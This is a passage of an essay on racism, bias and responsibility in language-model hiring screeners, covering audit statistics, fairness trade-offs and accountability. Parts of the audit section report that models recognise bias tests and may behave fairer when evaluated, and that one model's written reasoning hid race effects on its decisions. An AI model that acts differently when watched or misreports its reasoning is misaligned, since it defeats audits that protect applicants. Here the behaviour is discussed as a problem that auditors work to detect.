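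That reading also preserves the contrast with people. If two screeners would make the same decisions in every possible setting, it is hard to see why we should call only one of them racist, however differently they work inside. But a person who hates a racial group is racist even if they would never act on the hatred.

The dispute over whether a language model is only a tool leaves a problem. Smolin and Wilder found signs of stable beliefs in highly capable models. If such a model also had stable false beliefs about Black people, norms of thought might apply to it as well as norms about outcomes. Scott already holds that an institution can be racist in two ways, through its policies or through having many racist members, so allowing two ways for language models would not be a large change. But unbiased results in every setting would then not be enough to show that a model that thinks isn't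 racist. The evidence of a mind is much weaker for a simple résumé screener, so testing its outcomes seems enough.

### Verdicts on five cases

The table applies the three families of accounts, along with Kelly's account of bias, to five cases. The doxastic column covers the model's own attitudes, so it leaves out Scott's separate test for algorithms. Under that test, anything classed as racial bias in the last column would be racist.

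| Case | Volitional: is it racist? | Doxastic: is it racist? | Structural: is it racist? | Norm-theoretic: is it biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A résumé screener that favours white names | Only if someone's racial ill will or disregard shaped it | Only if it has distorted attitudes about race | Yes, if it helps keep Black applicants worse off | Yes, since equal résumés get unequal decisions |
| A model that writes a racist character for a novel | No, unless racial contempt lies behind the request or the model's design | No, since portraying a belief isn't holding it | Usually not, but it depends on what the book does in society | No, unless it regularly demeans one group in its own portrayals |
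| A chatbot that abuses a group on instruction | Yes, if the instruction comes from racial hatred | Not on this evidence, since it may only be obeying | Yes, if the abuse helps keep the group down | Yes, since it singles out one group for abuse |
| A screener that favours Black applicants over equally qualified white ones | Only if ill will or disregard towards white applicants shaped it | Only if it has distorted attitudes about race | Usually not, since it doesn't support the existing hierarchy | Yes, by the same standard as the first screener |
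| A tool that errs at random | No | No | Usually not | No, though it is inaccurate |

The novel is the best case for pluralism, because a single verdict on the sentence, the book and the model will be wrong about at least one of them. If the character argues that Black people are subhuman, the sentence is racist because of its content, but the novel may be an attack on racism, and the model has only done what a novelist does. Scott uses the term "racist tell" for something that is strong evidence of racism without itself making anyone racist. The same sentence would be a racist tell in a private letter, but it is hardly evidence about the writer when a character says it.

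On the volitional account, whether the chatbot is racist depends on who gave the instruction. If the user hates the group, the chatbot becomes racist as an instrument of that hatred. If a safety tester who hates nobody gives the same instruction to see whether the chatbot will refuse, it does not become racist, although the text it produces may be just as vile. For Kelly, the abuse is biased in both cases, just as the blackmailed referee's decisions are biased although he has no preference for either team. A structural theorist will care whether anyone outside the test reads the abuse.

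The screener that favours Black applicants shows a limit of the norm-theoretic account. If the standard is that equal résumés should get equal decisions, both screeners violate it in the same way, and the account cannot explain why the one that disfavours Black applicants seems to belong to a longer history of injustice. A structural account can explain this, so an employer could use both accounts, calling both screeners biased but only the one that disfavours Black applicants racist. Someone who thinks race should sometimes count in an applicant's favour, for instance to correct past discrimination, will dispute the standard itself.

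The random tool can look biased in a small sample, even though it seems the easiest case. Suppose it has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each qualified applicant, whatever their race. In batches of 100 Black and 100 white qualified applicants, the numbers of wrongful rejections will differ by five or more over a quarter of the time, by chance alone. 1000-Word Philosophy makes the same point with a lottery that members of one race happen to win less often, which isn't racist if the draw is truly random. Public Discourse describes a similar gap between process and result, in which ChatGPT randomly generates a description of a philosopher's work that happens to exaggerate its importance.

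Even random errors by a hiring tool can harm some applicants more than others. A wrongful rejection does more damage to an applicant with no other interviews than to one with ten. If past discrimination explains why Black applicants more often have no other interviews, a structural theorist could object to the tool even though it treats everyone alike.

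## What a bias audit should measure

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs or decisions differ across groups in ways that violate a stated standard. An employer auditing its résumé screener can examine the people who built and run it, the model inside it, or the decisions it produces. Which matters most depends partly on what the employer thinks racism is.

### People, model and results

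On a volitional account, an auditor has to look for ill will or disregard by reviewing how people built, tested and deployed the screener. Test plans and emails can show which gaps they checked for, who saw the results, and what they did next. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, states in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that an employer with two about equally valid ways of selecting people should use the one with the smaller adverse effect on any racial group. If the employer knew of a fairer screener that worked just as well, the auditor can ask why it kept its own. Being tied to a contract would be an innocent reason. The review may find disregard behind a screener that treats everyone equally, or no disregard behind one with a large racial gap.

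On a doxastic account, the auditor has to look for distorted racial content inside the model. The auditor can use association tests, like the word lists that Bai and colleagues gave to GPT-4, or run a probe on the model's internal activity while it processes a résumé. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combined association tests with tests of hiring recommendations on six models that anyone can download. The two kinds of test gave consistent results for gender, but that doesn't show that the associations caused the recommendations.

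On a structural account, an audit should look for unequal results in use. The auditor needs data on the employer's real applicants, from the first screening to the job offer, and should also ask who never applied. In *Linguistic Triggers*, the models played job seekers as well as recruiters. Models playing non-white job seekers expressed less interest in a job when the advert contained wording that hinted at exclusion. This is weak evidence of how people would react, but an auditor should take the possibility seriously, because an employer whose adverts put Black people off could still have equal selection rates among those who apply.

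In the name-swap test, an auditor submits the same résumé under different names. The test checks one norm, that equal résumés should get equal decisions, and it draws more on the theory of bias than on any theory of racism.

### The 50 to 35 gap

In the invented résumé case, the screener advances 50 of 100 résumés under white-associated names and 35 of the same 100 under Black-associated ones. The quickest check is to divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 35/50 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The higher rate is always the denominator, so a screener that favoured Black names by the same amount would also have a ratio of 0.70.

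Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal test of discrimination. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a disparate impact. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the planned date. The ratio would still be useful as a warning sign if the guidelines were withdrawn.

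The four-fifths rule is crude, however, because it doesn't account for how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67. But if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men instead.

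An auditor who has decisions on the same résumés under both names can learn more by comparing the pairs. Suppose the 100 pairs came out like this:

| | Advanced under the Black-associated name | Rejected under the Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced under the white-associated name** | 30 | 20 |
| **Rejected under the white-associated name** | 5 | 45 |

The 75 résumés that got the same decision twice provide no evidence about which names the screener favours. If it favours neither, each of the other 25 should be as likely to go one way as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, measures how far the split departs from even:

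(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 225 / 25 = 9

A value at least this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.003). Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 7.84 here (p ≈ 0.005).

The strength of the evidence depends on how many résumés had a different outcome when the name changed, as well as on the totals. If 50 résumés had advanced only under the white names and a different 35 only under the Black names, the ratio would still be 0.70. But McNemar's statistic would be 15²/85, or about 2.6, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about one time in ten. Names would strongly affect this screener's decisions, but it wouldn't clearly favour either group.

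Gao and colleagues set their models to give the same answer every time, so repeating the test on the same résumés should give the same gap. The gap could still partly reflect chance, because the auditor could have chosen other résumés or names. A screener might react to a few particular names, perhaps because they also suggest an applicant's age or class. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, and acknowledge that this limits what their study can show about individual names.

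### The same gap with no effect of names

Now suppose that 100 white people and 100 Black people really apply. The screener ignores their names but favours anyone whom a current employee has recommended, advancing 70% of applicants with a recommendation and 20% of those without. The staff are mostly white, and they have recommended 60 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black ones. The numbers who advance are:

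- White applicants: 0.70 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 42 + 8 = 50
- Black applicants: 0.70 × 30 + 0.20 × 70 = 21 + 14 = 35

The selection ratio is 0.70 again, so the screener fails the outcome test. But it passes the name-swap test, because no decision changes when an auditor swaps the names on all 200 applications. The statistical evidence for the gap is weaker than before, because the auditor can no longer compare pairs. A standard test for two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.03.

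Both results are correct. The screener doesn't respond to names, and Black applicants do worse under it. Whether this makes it biased depends on whether recommendations help predict who will do the job well. If they don't, the screener is excluding Black applicants for a reason unrelated to how well they would do the job. If the screener had favoured applicants with a nursing licence for a nursing job, the same gap would reflect a genuine requirement, although a structural theorist would ask why fewer Black applicants had the licence.

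In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate score gaps due to qualifications from those due to proxies. They generated 60,884 fictional résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race and gender roughly as they do among real workers. Models scored the résumés for suitability from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated how much of each race or gender gap came from education and experience, and how much from names and home states, in 120 combinations of model, occupation, trait and résumé format. In 53 of these, qualifications and proxies both had an effect. In six, effects in opposite directions cancelled out, so the overall gap was close to zero even though the model was not treating the groups alike.

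Two biases could easily cancel out in the invented screener. If it still favoured recommendations but also gave Black names a boost worth 15 extra places, it would advance 50 applicants from each group and pass the outcome test. An auditor would need a name-swap test to find the preference for Black names, and a separate test that changed the recommendations to find the preference for recommended applicants.

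Yu and colleagues recognise that classifying a feature as a qualification or a proxy requires judgement. They count years of experience as a qualification, but someone whom employers have turned away because of race will have less of it.

### What recent hiring audits found

With enough pairs, an auditor can be sure of even a small gap. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two copies different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Their version of McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 186, far more than chance would explain, yet the gap is only 2.12 percentage points. The rate at which the model advanced applicants with Black names would be less than four-fifths of the rate for white names only if it advanced fewer than about 11% of applicants with white names.

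How large a gap is therefore depends on the overall success rate. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment on human employers by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, and the rate for applicants with white names was about 3.2 percentage points higher. Applicants with white names therefore got 50% more callbacks, so the ratio of the Black callback rate to the white one was about 0.67. An employer needs an auditor to report both the gap and the ratio.

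An audit should also report which group a gap favours. An employer who hears only that a screener is "racially biased" may assume that it disfavours Black applicants and try to correct for that. If the gap already favours them, the correction could widen it. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, every gap that emerged favoured Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B went from favouring Black candidates by 2 points to favouring them by 11 when the prompt included details about the company. Karvonen and Marks suspected that remarks about diversity on the company's careers page were causing the gaps, but deleting those remarks left the gaps about the same in three leading models. On a structural account of racism, the direction of a gap can also change whether the screener counts as racist.

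Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 audit sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates at a time. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent differences, so they required stronger evidence for each. They found no racial differences that met this stricter standard.

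Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities in the rankings for medical triage. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 of a place as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. A larger follow-up on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 of a place. In lending and triage, penalties of up to 0.132 and 0.232 could have gone unnoticed. These results are reassuring about names in simple hiring prompts, but they don't show that the models are unbiased in every use.

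Results can also depend on which output an auditor measures. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that covered two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average, whether they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The suggested jobs differed much less by gender, with slightly more management jobs for men. Racial gaps were less consistent across models than the gender gap.

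But the versions also differed in wording. The male ones used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. Keita and colleagues tested this by giving both versions the same adjectives. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording explained the rest. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of a name should therefore change only the name.

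### Wording, realism and models that recognise a test

Since names matter mostly for borderline applicants, anything in the prompt that changes who is borderline can change the size of a gap. In a simple test, most qualified applicants might be clear acceptances. If the employer tells the model to accept only the top 10%, many of them become borderline, and a slight preference for some names can decide the result.

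The explanation about borderline applicants covers only part of what Karvonen and Marks found. When they added details about the company Meta and asked for a plain yes or no, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first. It returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective, which fits the explanation. But the explanation would not have predicted the effect of Meta's details or the direction of the gap.

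Details in a prompt may matter more than its phrasing. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their instructions, and at first the results for Black applicants seemed to reverse. But in this part of the study, the Black names were on a different mix of applications from the white names. When they compared the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 rating points to −0.01. *Linguistic Triggers* instead changed the content of the job advert. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates by 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. However, the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which a real résumé seldom contains.

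A model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application under four names, one for each racial group, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties between names don't show that they were hiding a preference. The ties don't show that the models are fair either, because identical applications deserve equal ranks and a model that was only being careful would also tie them.

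The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing names among applications of varying quality. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. With a multiple-choice question the figure was 70%, but the models also picked the fairness answer for 74% of sets with no racial contrast, so they had evidently taken the idea from the list of answers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in *EvalDetectBench*. Leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, but a question that detects this well in one model may do little better than chance in another.

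A model can look fairer in an audit than it is in use if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which did not concern race, found that adding a sentence telling models the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias being measured. Most of the models had probably not been treating every prompt as a test already, because then the sentence should have made no difference. The sentence may also have worked as a reminder to be careful. Under either explanation, an audit may understate a bias if its prompts are obviously a test.

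An employer can avoid much of this by testing the screener on real applications with its usual prompt. It would submit a copy of each application under another name, separately from the original, and compare the decisions. Each request would look like the screener's normal work.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Once an auditor compares real groups instead of copies of the same résumé, it is no longer obvious what equal treatment requires. The groups may differ in the share of members who would do the job well, which statisticians call the base rate. These rates can differ because of past injustice, such as unequal access to training, without any difference in natural ability.

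Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A would do the job well, but 35 of 100 in group B. A screener that advanced exactly these people would have a selection ratio of 35/50 = 0.70, below the four-fifths mark. In this case, no screener could be perfectly accurate and also select both groups at equal rates.

Real screeners make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose a screener gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and advances those with 0.8. The scores are calibrated, meaning they are accurate as probabilities within each group. In each group, 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 would do the job well, as would 20% of those who score 0.2.

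| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 (advanced) | 50, of whom 40 would do well | 25, of whom 20 would do well |
| Score of 0.2 (rejected) | 50, of whom 10 would do well | 75, of whom 15 would do well |
| Share of good applicants advanced | 40/50 = 80% | 20/35 = 57% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants advanced | 10/50 = 20% | 5/65 = 8% |

A score means the same thing in both groups, but a good applicant from group B is much less likely to advance than one from group A. To raise the share of good group B applicants who advance from 57% to 80%, the employer would have to advance eight more of them. Only one in five applicants with a score of 0.2 is good, and the scores don't show which, so the employer would have to advance 40 more people to include those eight. It would then advance 65 people from group B, 37 of them unsuitable, compared with 50 from group A, 10 of them unsuitable.

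A better scoring method would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for any score. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its good applicants, and x the average score of its unsuitable ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the group must equal its base rate:

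p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If good applicants have the same average score in both groups, and unsuitable applicants do too, then the left side is the same for both groups. The right side must then also be the same, so the base rates are equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes several responses to results like this. Some researchers loosen the definitions until they are compatible, while others prioritize some measures over others. A defender of calibration can say that the screener treats any two people with the same prospects alike, and that more good applicants from group B miss out only because the evidence for them looks weaker. A defender of equal error rates can answer that good applicants from group B may have weaker evidence through no fault of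 their own, and that the employer is penalizing them for it.

No calculation can settle that dispute, so an auditor has to choose a standard and defend it. For a résumé screener, it seems reasonable to insist on equal decisions for identical résumés, and to treat unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate. If the gap turns out to come from a feature that doesn't predict good work, the employer should stop using that feature. Equal error rates are harder to use here, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Its records of who did well may also reflect the prejudices of the managers who wrote them.

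Making the selection ratio itself the target would be a mistake because, as Raghavan and Kim warn, developers can game it. In the recommendations example, advancing five more Black applicants at random would raise the ratio to 40/50 = 0.80 but leave in place the rule that caused the gap. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining such ratios with other tests during development, when a firm has information that a court may be unable to reconstruct years later.

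Some complaints about a screener don't involve comparing groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. An applicant whom a carelessly built tool rejects at random has a non-comparative complaint, even if the tool makes the same number of mistakes in every group.

### When the internal cause matters

An auditor can show that a screener treats identical résumés differently without looking inside it, but evidence about its internals can help in deciding what to repair.

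Karvonen and Marks used such evidence to reduce the gaps they had found. They recorded the internal activity of several open models, which takes the form of long lists of numbers, while the models read texts that signalled a Black or a white person. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, u, along which the activity varied with race. Then, as a model read a résumé, they replaced its activity v with

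v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

v·u measures how far the activity lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people averaged 4 on this measure and texts about Black people averaged −2, the midpoint would be 1, and the edit would set every résumé to 1. They did the same for gender. The edit cut most gaps to under 1 point and all of them to under 2.5, whereas written instructions not to discriminate had failed. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

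The edit can also help identify a cause. Karvonen and Marks added a line to some résumés about an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and to others about one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the first group, but they might have been responding to the colleges' prestige or academic focus. The edit reduced this gap too, although the researchers had derived it from texts that didn't involve these colleges. That is good evidence that the models were responding largely to race.

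An employer could find the cause of the 50 to 35 gap without this technique, by swapping the names and then the recommendations to see which of them mattered. The technique is more useful when one feature, such as a college's name, carries several meanings that an auditor can't vary separately. It may also matter to a process review, because a developer who knows of an easy repair and doesn't use it has to explain why.

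A model can have a direction that tracks race without having a racist belief. It needs to know which names are common among Black Americans to answer ordinary questions about history, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed almost no racial gap with simple prompts. On Scott's account, the auditor would have to find a state about race that distorts other judgements. The auditor could locate the model's internal estimate of an applicant's competence and check whether shifting the model's activity along the race direction changes that estimate. The direction might also include associations with class or region, so the auditor would need to compare the result with those for applicants who differ in those ways but not in race.

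An audit can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Internal evidence would be most valuable if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. If a screener treated names equally only when its activity matched the pattern for evaluation, it would pass every test it detected. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity could suppress that pattern and repeat the name-swap test. An auditor who saw only the outputs would have to make the test realistic enough that the model processed it as ordinary use.

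## Who is responsible for a discriminatory output

An audit can show that a screener rejects people because of their names without showing who is responsible. In the hypothetical résumé case, the developer didn't choose the gap, the employer didn't know about it, and the recruiter saw only the applicants the screener advanced. None of them meant any harm. Some theories of discrimination make it hard to identify a wrong in such a case, so the first question is whether there was one.

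### Whether anyone is wronged when nobody meant harm

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, observe that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define the term. Harming people means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means denying them something they are owed. A firm that wins a contract with a better offer harms its rival but doesn't wrong it. A burglar who finds nothing worth taking wrongs the householder but may do little harm.

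Disrespect-based theories hold that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat someone as an equal. In Benjamin Eidelson's version, the person deciding gives someone's interests or autonomy too little weight. A résumé screener doesn't weigh anyone's interests, so the disrespect would have to lie in the employer's choice to use it. In Deborah Hellman's version, an act is wrong if it demeans someone, which depends on its social meaning, not the agent's intentions. This version fits software better, but every rejected applicant may get the same polite email, which hardly demeans anyone. Hellman could reply that sorting people by racially distinctive names is itself demeaning, given the history of that practice. She would then have to answer Pierce's question about Glasgow's mortgage system, which is why a program can show disrespect if an earthquake can't.

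In *Moral Judgments of Discrimination*, Hallsson and Hvid used invented cases of workplace discrimination to test how ordinary people react to these two kinds of disrespect. All participants responded to disrespect that an act expressed, but only Independents and Republicans responded to differences in how the decision-maker had deliberated. The result suggests that people who agree that a decision was discriminatory may object to different things about it, though it can't settle which theory is right.

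Harm-based theories, of which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's is the best known, hold that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. They apply easily to the screener, since an applicant loses an interview whatever anyone intended. But a fair screener filling fifty interview slots also makes someone worse off with every rejection. A harm theorist therefore has to explain which losses count, perhaps by giving more weight to losses for people already badly off.

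These theories have more trouble explaining wrongful discrimination that causes no harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager decides to fire an employee but forgets to hand over the notice. If the manager's reason was the employee's race, something has gone wrong morally even though the employee still has a job.

Garcia makes the opposite objection to Lippert-Rasmussen's theory, that it implies discrimination is nearly everywhere. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that an expensive country club discriminates against poor people, because their poverty explains why they can't join. He also holds that indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule harms a group, can only happen to groups that others often treat worse. Garcia objects that this leaves out newly arrived immigrants whom bigots have only begun to target. Garcia prefers to say that indirect racial discrimination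 doesn't exist. On this view, when a neutral rule hurts Black people, the proper worry is that someone is using it as cover, or that nobody cared enough to prevent the harm.

Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose a way to resolve this dispute. They argue that philosophers have looked for a single moral wrong, such as harm or disrespect, and that every candidate fails in some cases. In their view, all wrongful discrimination shares a more general flaw, which is that it is biased. They draw on Kelly's account of bias as a departure from a norm, which allows for many moral considerations.

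The proposal fits the résumé case well. The screener departs from the norm that equal résumés should get equal decisions, so its decisions are flawed even if they insult nobody and every rejected applicant finds a better job. But bias alone doesn't explain how serious a wrong is. A program that recommends songs could favour one group's music as systematically as a screener favours one group's names, and far less would be at stake. We still need to appeal to harm and disrespect to explain the difference. We can also know that a decision is flawed without knowing who is responsible for it.

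### Attributability and accountability

A guest who trips over a rug and breaks a lamp hasn't revealed anything about his character, but he should still offer to pay for it. The philosopher Gary Watson's 1996 article *Two Faces of Responsibility* distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses that person's values or character. Someone is accountable for an act if others can fairly demand a response from them, such as an explanation, an apology or a repair.

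The distinction is useful for implicit bias. Ms. Verano, the teacher in Blum's example who is uneasy with Black parents, may sincerely want to serve all her pupils equally. Holroyd and Daniel Kelly would say that her unease belongs to her character, while Levy would mostly excuse her. Robin Zheng argued in 2016 that people can be accountable for actions that their implicit biases cause, even if those actions don't reflect their values. On this view, the parents can ask Ms. Verano to give their children as much attention as the others without first deciding what kind of person she is. That seems right, because the children need the attention whatever her character.

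For a language model, attributability depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which is unsettled. Accountability is easier to rule out, at least for present systems. A chatbot can generate an apology, but it has no money to pay compensation and no authority to reopen an application, so a person or an organisation would have to do these things.

### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns follows rules that no person wrote, and may change them as it works, so its makers can't fully predict what it will do and its operators can't control it closely enough to be held responsible. Matthias concluded that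 a society has to choose between doing without such machines and accepting that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything they do.

The worry applies even to language models that don't learn while people use them, because a developer can't tell from a model's billions of parameters how it will treat a particular name.

The usual reply is that responsibility doesn't require such detailed foresight. A restaurant owner who leaves chicken in a warm kitchen can't know which customer will fall ill, but is still negligent because that kind of illness was foreseeable. Developers and employers can likewise foresee that a model trained on human writing may respond to race, and they can check for this with a name-swap test, which takes little effort.

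An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a rough formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a test costs $2,000 and would catch any racial gap, which the employer could then fix. If an undetected gap would cost rejected applicants $500,000 in earnings, skipping the test is negligent whenever the probability of a gap is above 2,000/500,000, or 0.4%. Many people would object to pricing fair treatment in dollars, and discrimination law doesn't generally work this way. But when a test is this cheap, the conclusion hardly depends on the dollar value placed on the harm.

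New research also changes what people can foresee. Developers who run only simple tests have had a much weaker excuse since 2025, when Karvonen and Marks showed that realistic details in a prompt can create racial gaps. Before then, a developer could reasonably have thought simple tests were enough.

Some duties come with a role and don't depend on predicting the outcome. An employer owes applicants a fair hearing whether it reads the résumés itself, hires an agency or installs software. It keeps that duty when it delegates the work, just as parents who hire a babysitter are still responsible for finding a suitable one.

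Foreseeability matters even on a volitional account, as Garcia's verdict on the fare increase shows. Garcia also argues that Haslanger's "non-accidental" link between race and harm comes down to foreseeability, since a result is an accident only if the agent neither intended nor foresaw it. But "accident" can mean either an unforeseen result or a coincidence, and this argument conflates the two. The first cigarette makers didn't foresee that smoking would cause lung cancer, but it was no coincidence that their customers got it. Likewise, segregation can systematically cause a racial gap that no one at the firm foresaw. The structural complaint then still holds, even if nobody is to blame.

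Negligence and role duties therefore settle who is to blame in most cases, but not all. Suppose a careful developer and a careful employer test a screener thoroughly, and it turns out to penalise a phrase common at certain churches, which no one had thought of as a sign of race. Nobody deserves blame, but the employer should still repair the damage. It can do so by running the rejected applications again without the phrase and reconsidering every applicant whose result changes.

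### Young and responsibility for unjust structures

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit was often the wrong way to respond to injustice. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, begins with Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat. Sandy can't afford one near her work, has to buy a car to get there, and then can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds. She faces homelessness even though the landlords, agents and employers she deals with have mostly behaved decently and within the law.

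Young calls the ordinary search for a culprit the liability model, and reserves it for cases where someone's act caused a harm. For cases like Sandy's, she proposes a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help sustain the unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility does not imply blame for the past, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and how easily they can organise with others.

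In word-of-mouth hiring, for example, when an employer's mostly white staff recommend their friends, neither the employer nor the friends have done anything unusual. A screener trained to favour recommended applicants continues the pattern. By Young's criteria, a developer that sells the screener to a thousand firms has more power to change this pattern than any one of those firms. Black applicants have the strongest interest in change but little power, so part of their responsibility may be to press others to act.

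Martha Nussbaum objects in the book's foreword that responsibility can't always be only forward-looking. If a developer ought to have changed its screener this year and didn't, it can be blamed for that next year. This seems correct, and the two models are compatible if failing to meet a shared responsibility can itself be a fault. Young avoids blame mainly for a practical reason, which is that accused people tend to defend themselves instead of cooperating. That is a good reason to be careful about when to blame someone, but it doesn't show that nobody is at fault.

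### Developer, employer and recruiter

Each account of racism focuses on different conduct by the people involved with the screener. The last row of the table lists the duties these people have under every account.

| | Developer | Employer | Recruiter who uses the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volitional** | Guilty of racism if it tolerated the gap because Black applicants bore it | Guilty of racism if it bought or kept the screener out of such disregard | Guilty of racism if indifference to Black applicants explains why they never checked a rejection |
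| **Doxastic** | At fault if its staff dismissed the gap because of a stereotype | At fault if its managers thought the gap reflected real differences between the races | At fault if a stereotype made them readier to trust rejections of Black applicants |
| **Structural** | Has the most power, since it can change the screener for every customer | Can change what the screener rewards and how it finds applicants | Can report patterns and press for changes, but has little power alone |
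| **Ordinary care** | Test before release and tell customers about known gaps | Test with its own prompt and real applications, then keep checking | Read the evidence before accepting a recommendation |

A developer that does no bias testing for any group is not racist on a volitional account, but it has still failed to take ordinary care, and the difference may matter little to a rejected applicant.

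If the model were racist on a belief-based account, that would not reduce anyone else's responsibility. An employer who puts a known bigot in charge of hiring is at fault, as is the bigot. An employer using a racist model would have even more reason to supervise it, because the model couldn't be held accountable for its share.

A user's responsibility grows with their control over the output. A recruiter who reads a ranked list has little control, while someone who writes the instructions has a great deal, as did the users who drew antisemitic replies from Grok. In a small firm, one person may buy the software, write the prompt and make the final decision, and that person then has all the duties in the last two columns.

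### "The model is racist" and "it is only a tool"

Calling a model racist could shield people by presenting the results of their decisions as a trait of the machine. Air Canada tried a similar defence in a case unrelated to race. Its chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, and the airline denied liability for the error. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called the argument remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay.

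The opposite claim, that a model "is only a tool", can also shield people. In eight studies published in 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues presented participants with cases of sex discrimination in hiring, by either a person or an algorithm. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible. They seemed to reason that the wrong was smaller because an algorithm has no prejudice. This is some evidence that the "only a tool" claim is the more dangerous of the two, because people tend to stop looking for who is responsible when they don't find a prejudiced person.

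In the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, the software company Workday offers a sophisticated version of the tool defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that customers switch on and configure the screening features, and that their own recruiters decide whom to reject. Even if this is true, Workday could still bear some responsibility, because whoever builds a ranking influences which applicants a busy recruiter reads about. The danger is that the employer will blame the software and the vendor will blame the employer, leaving the applicant with nobody to complain to.

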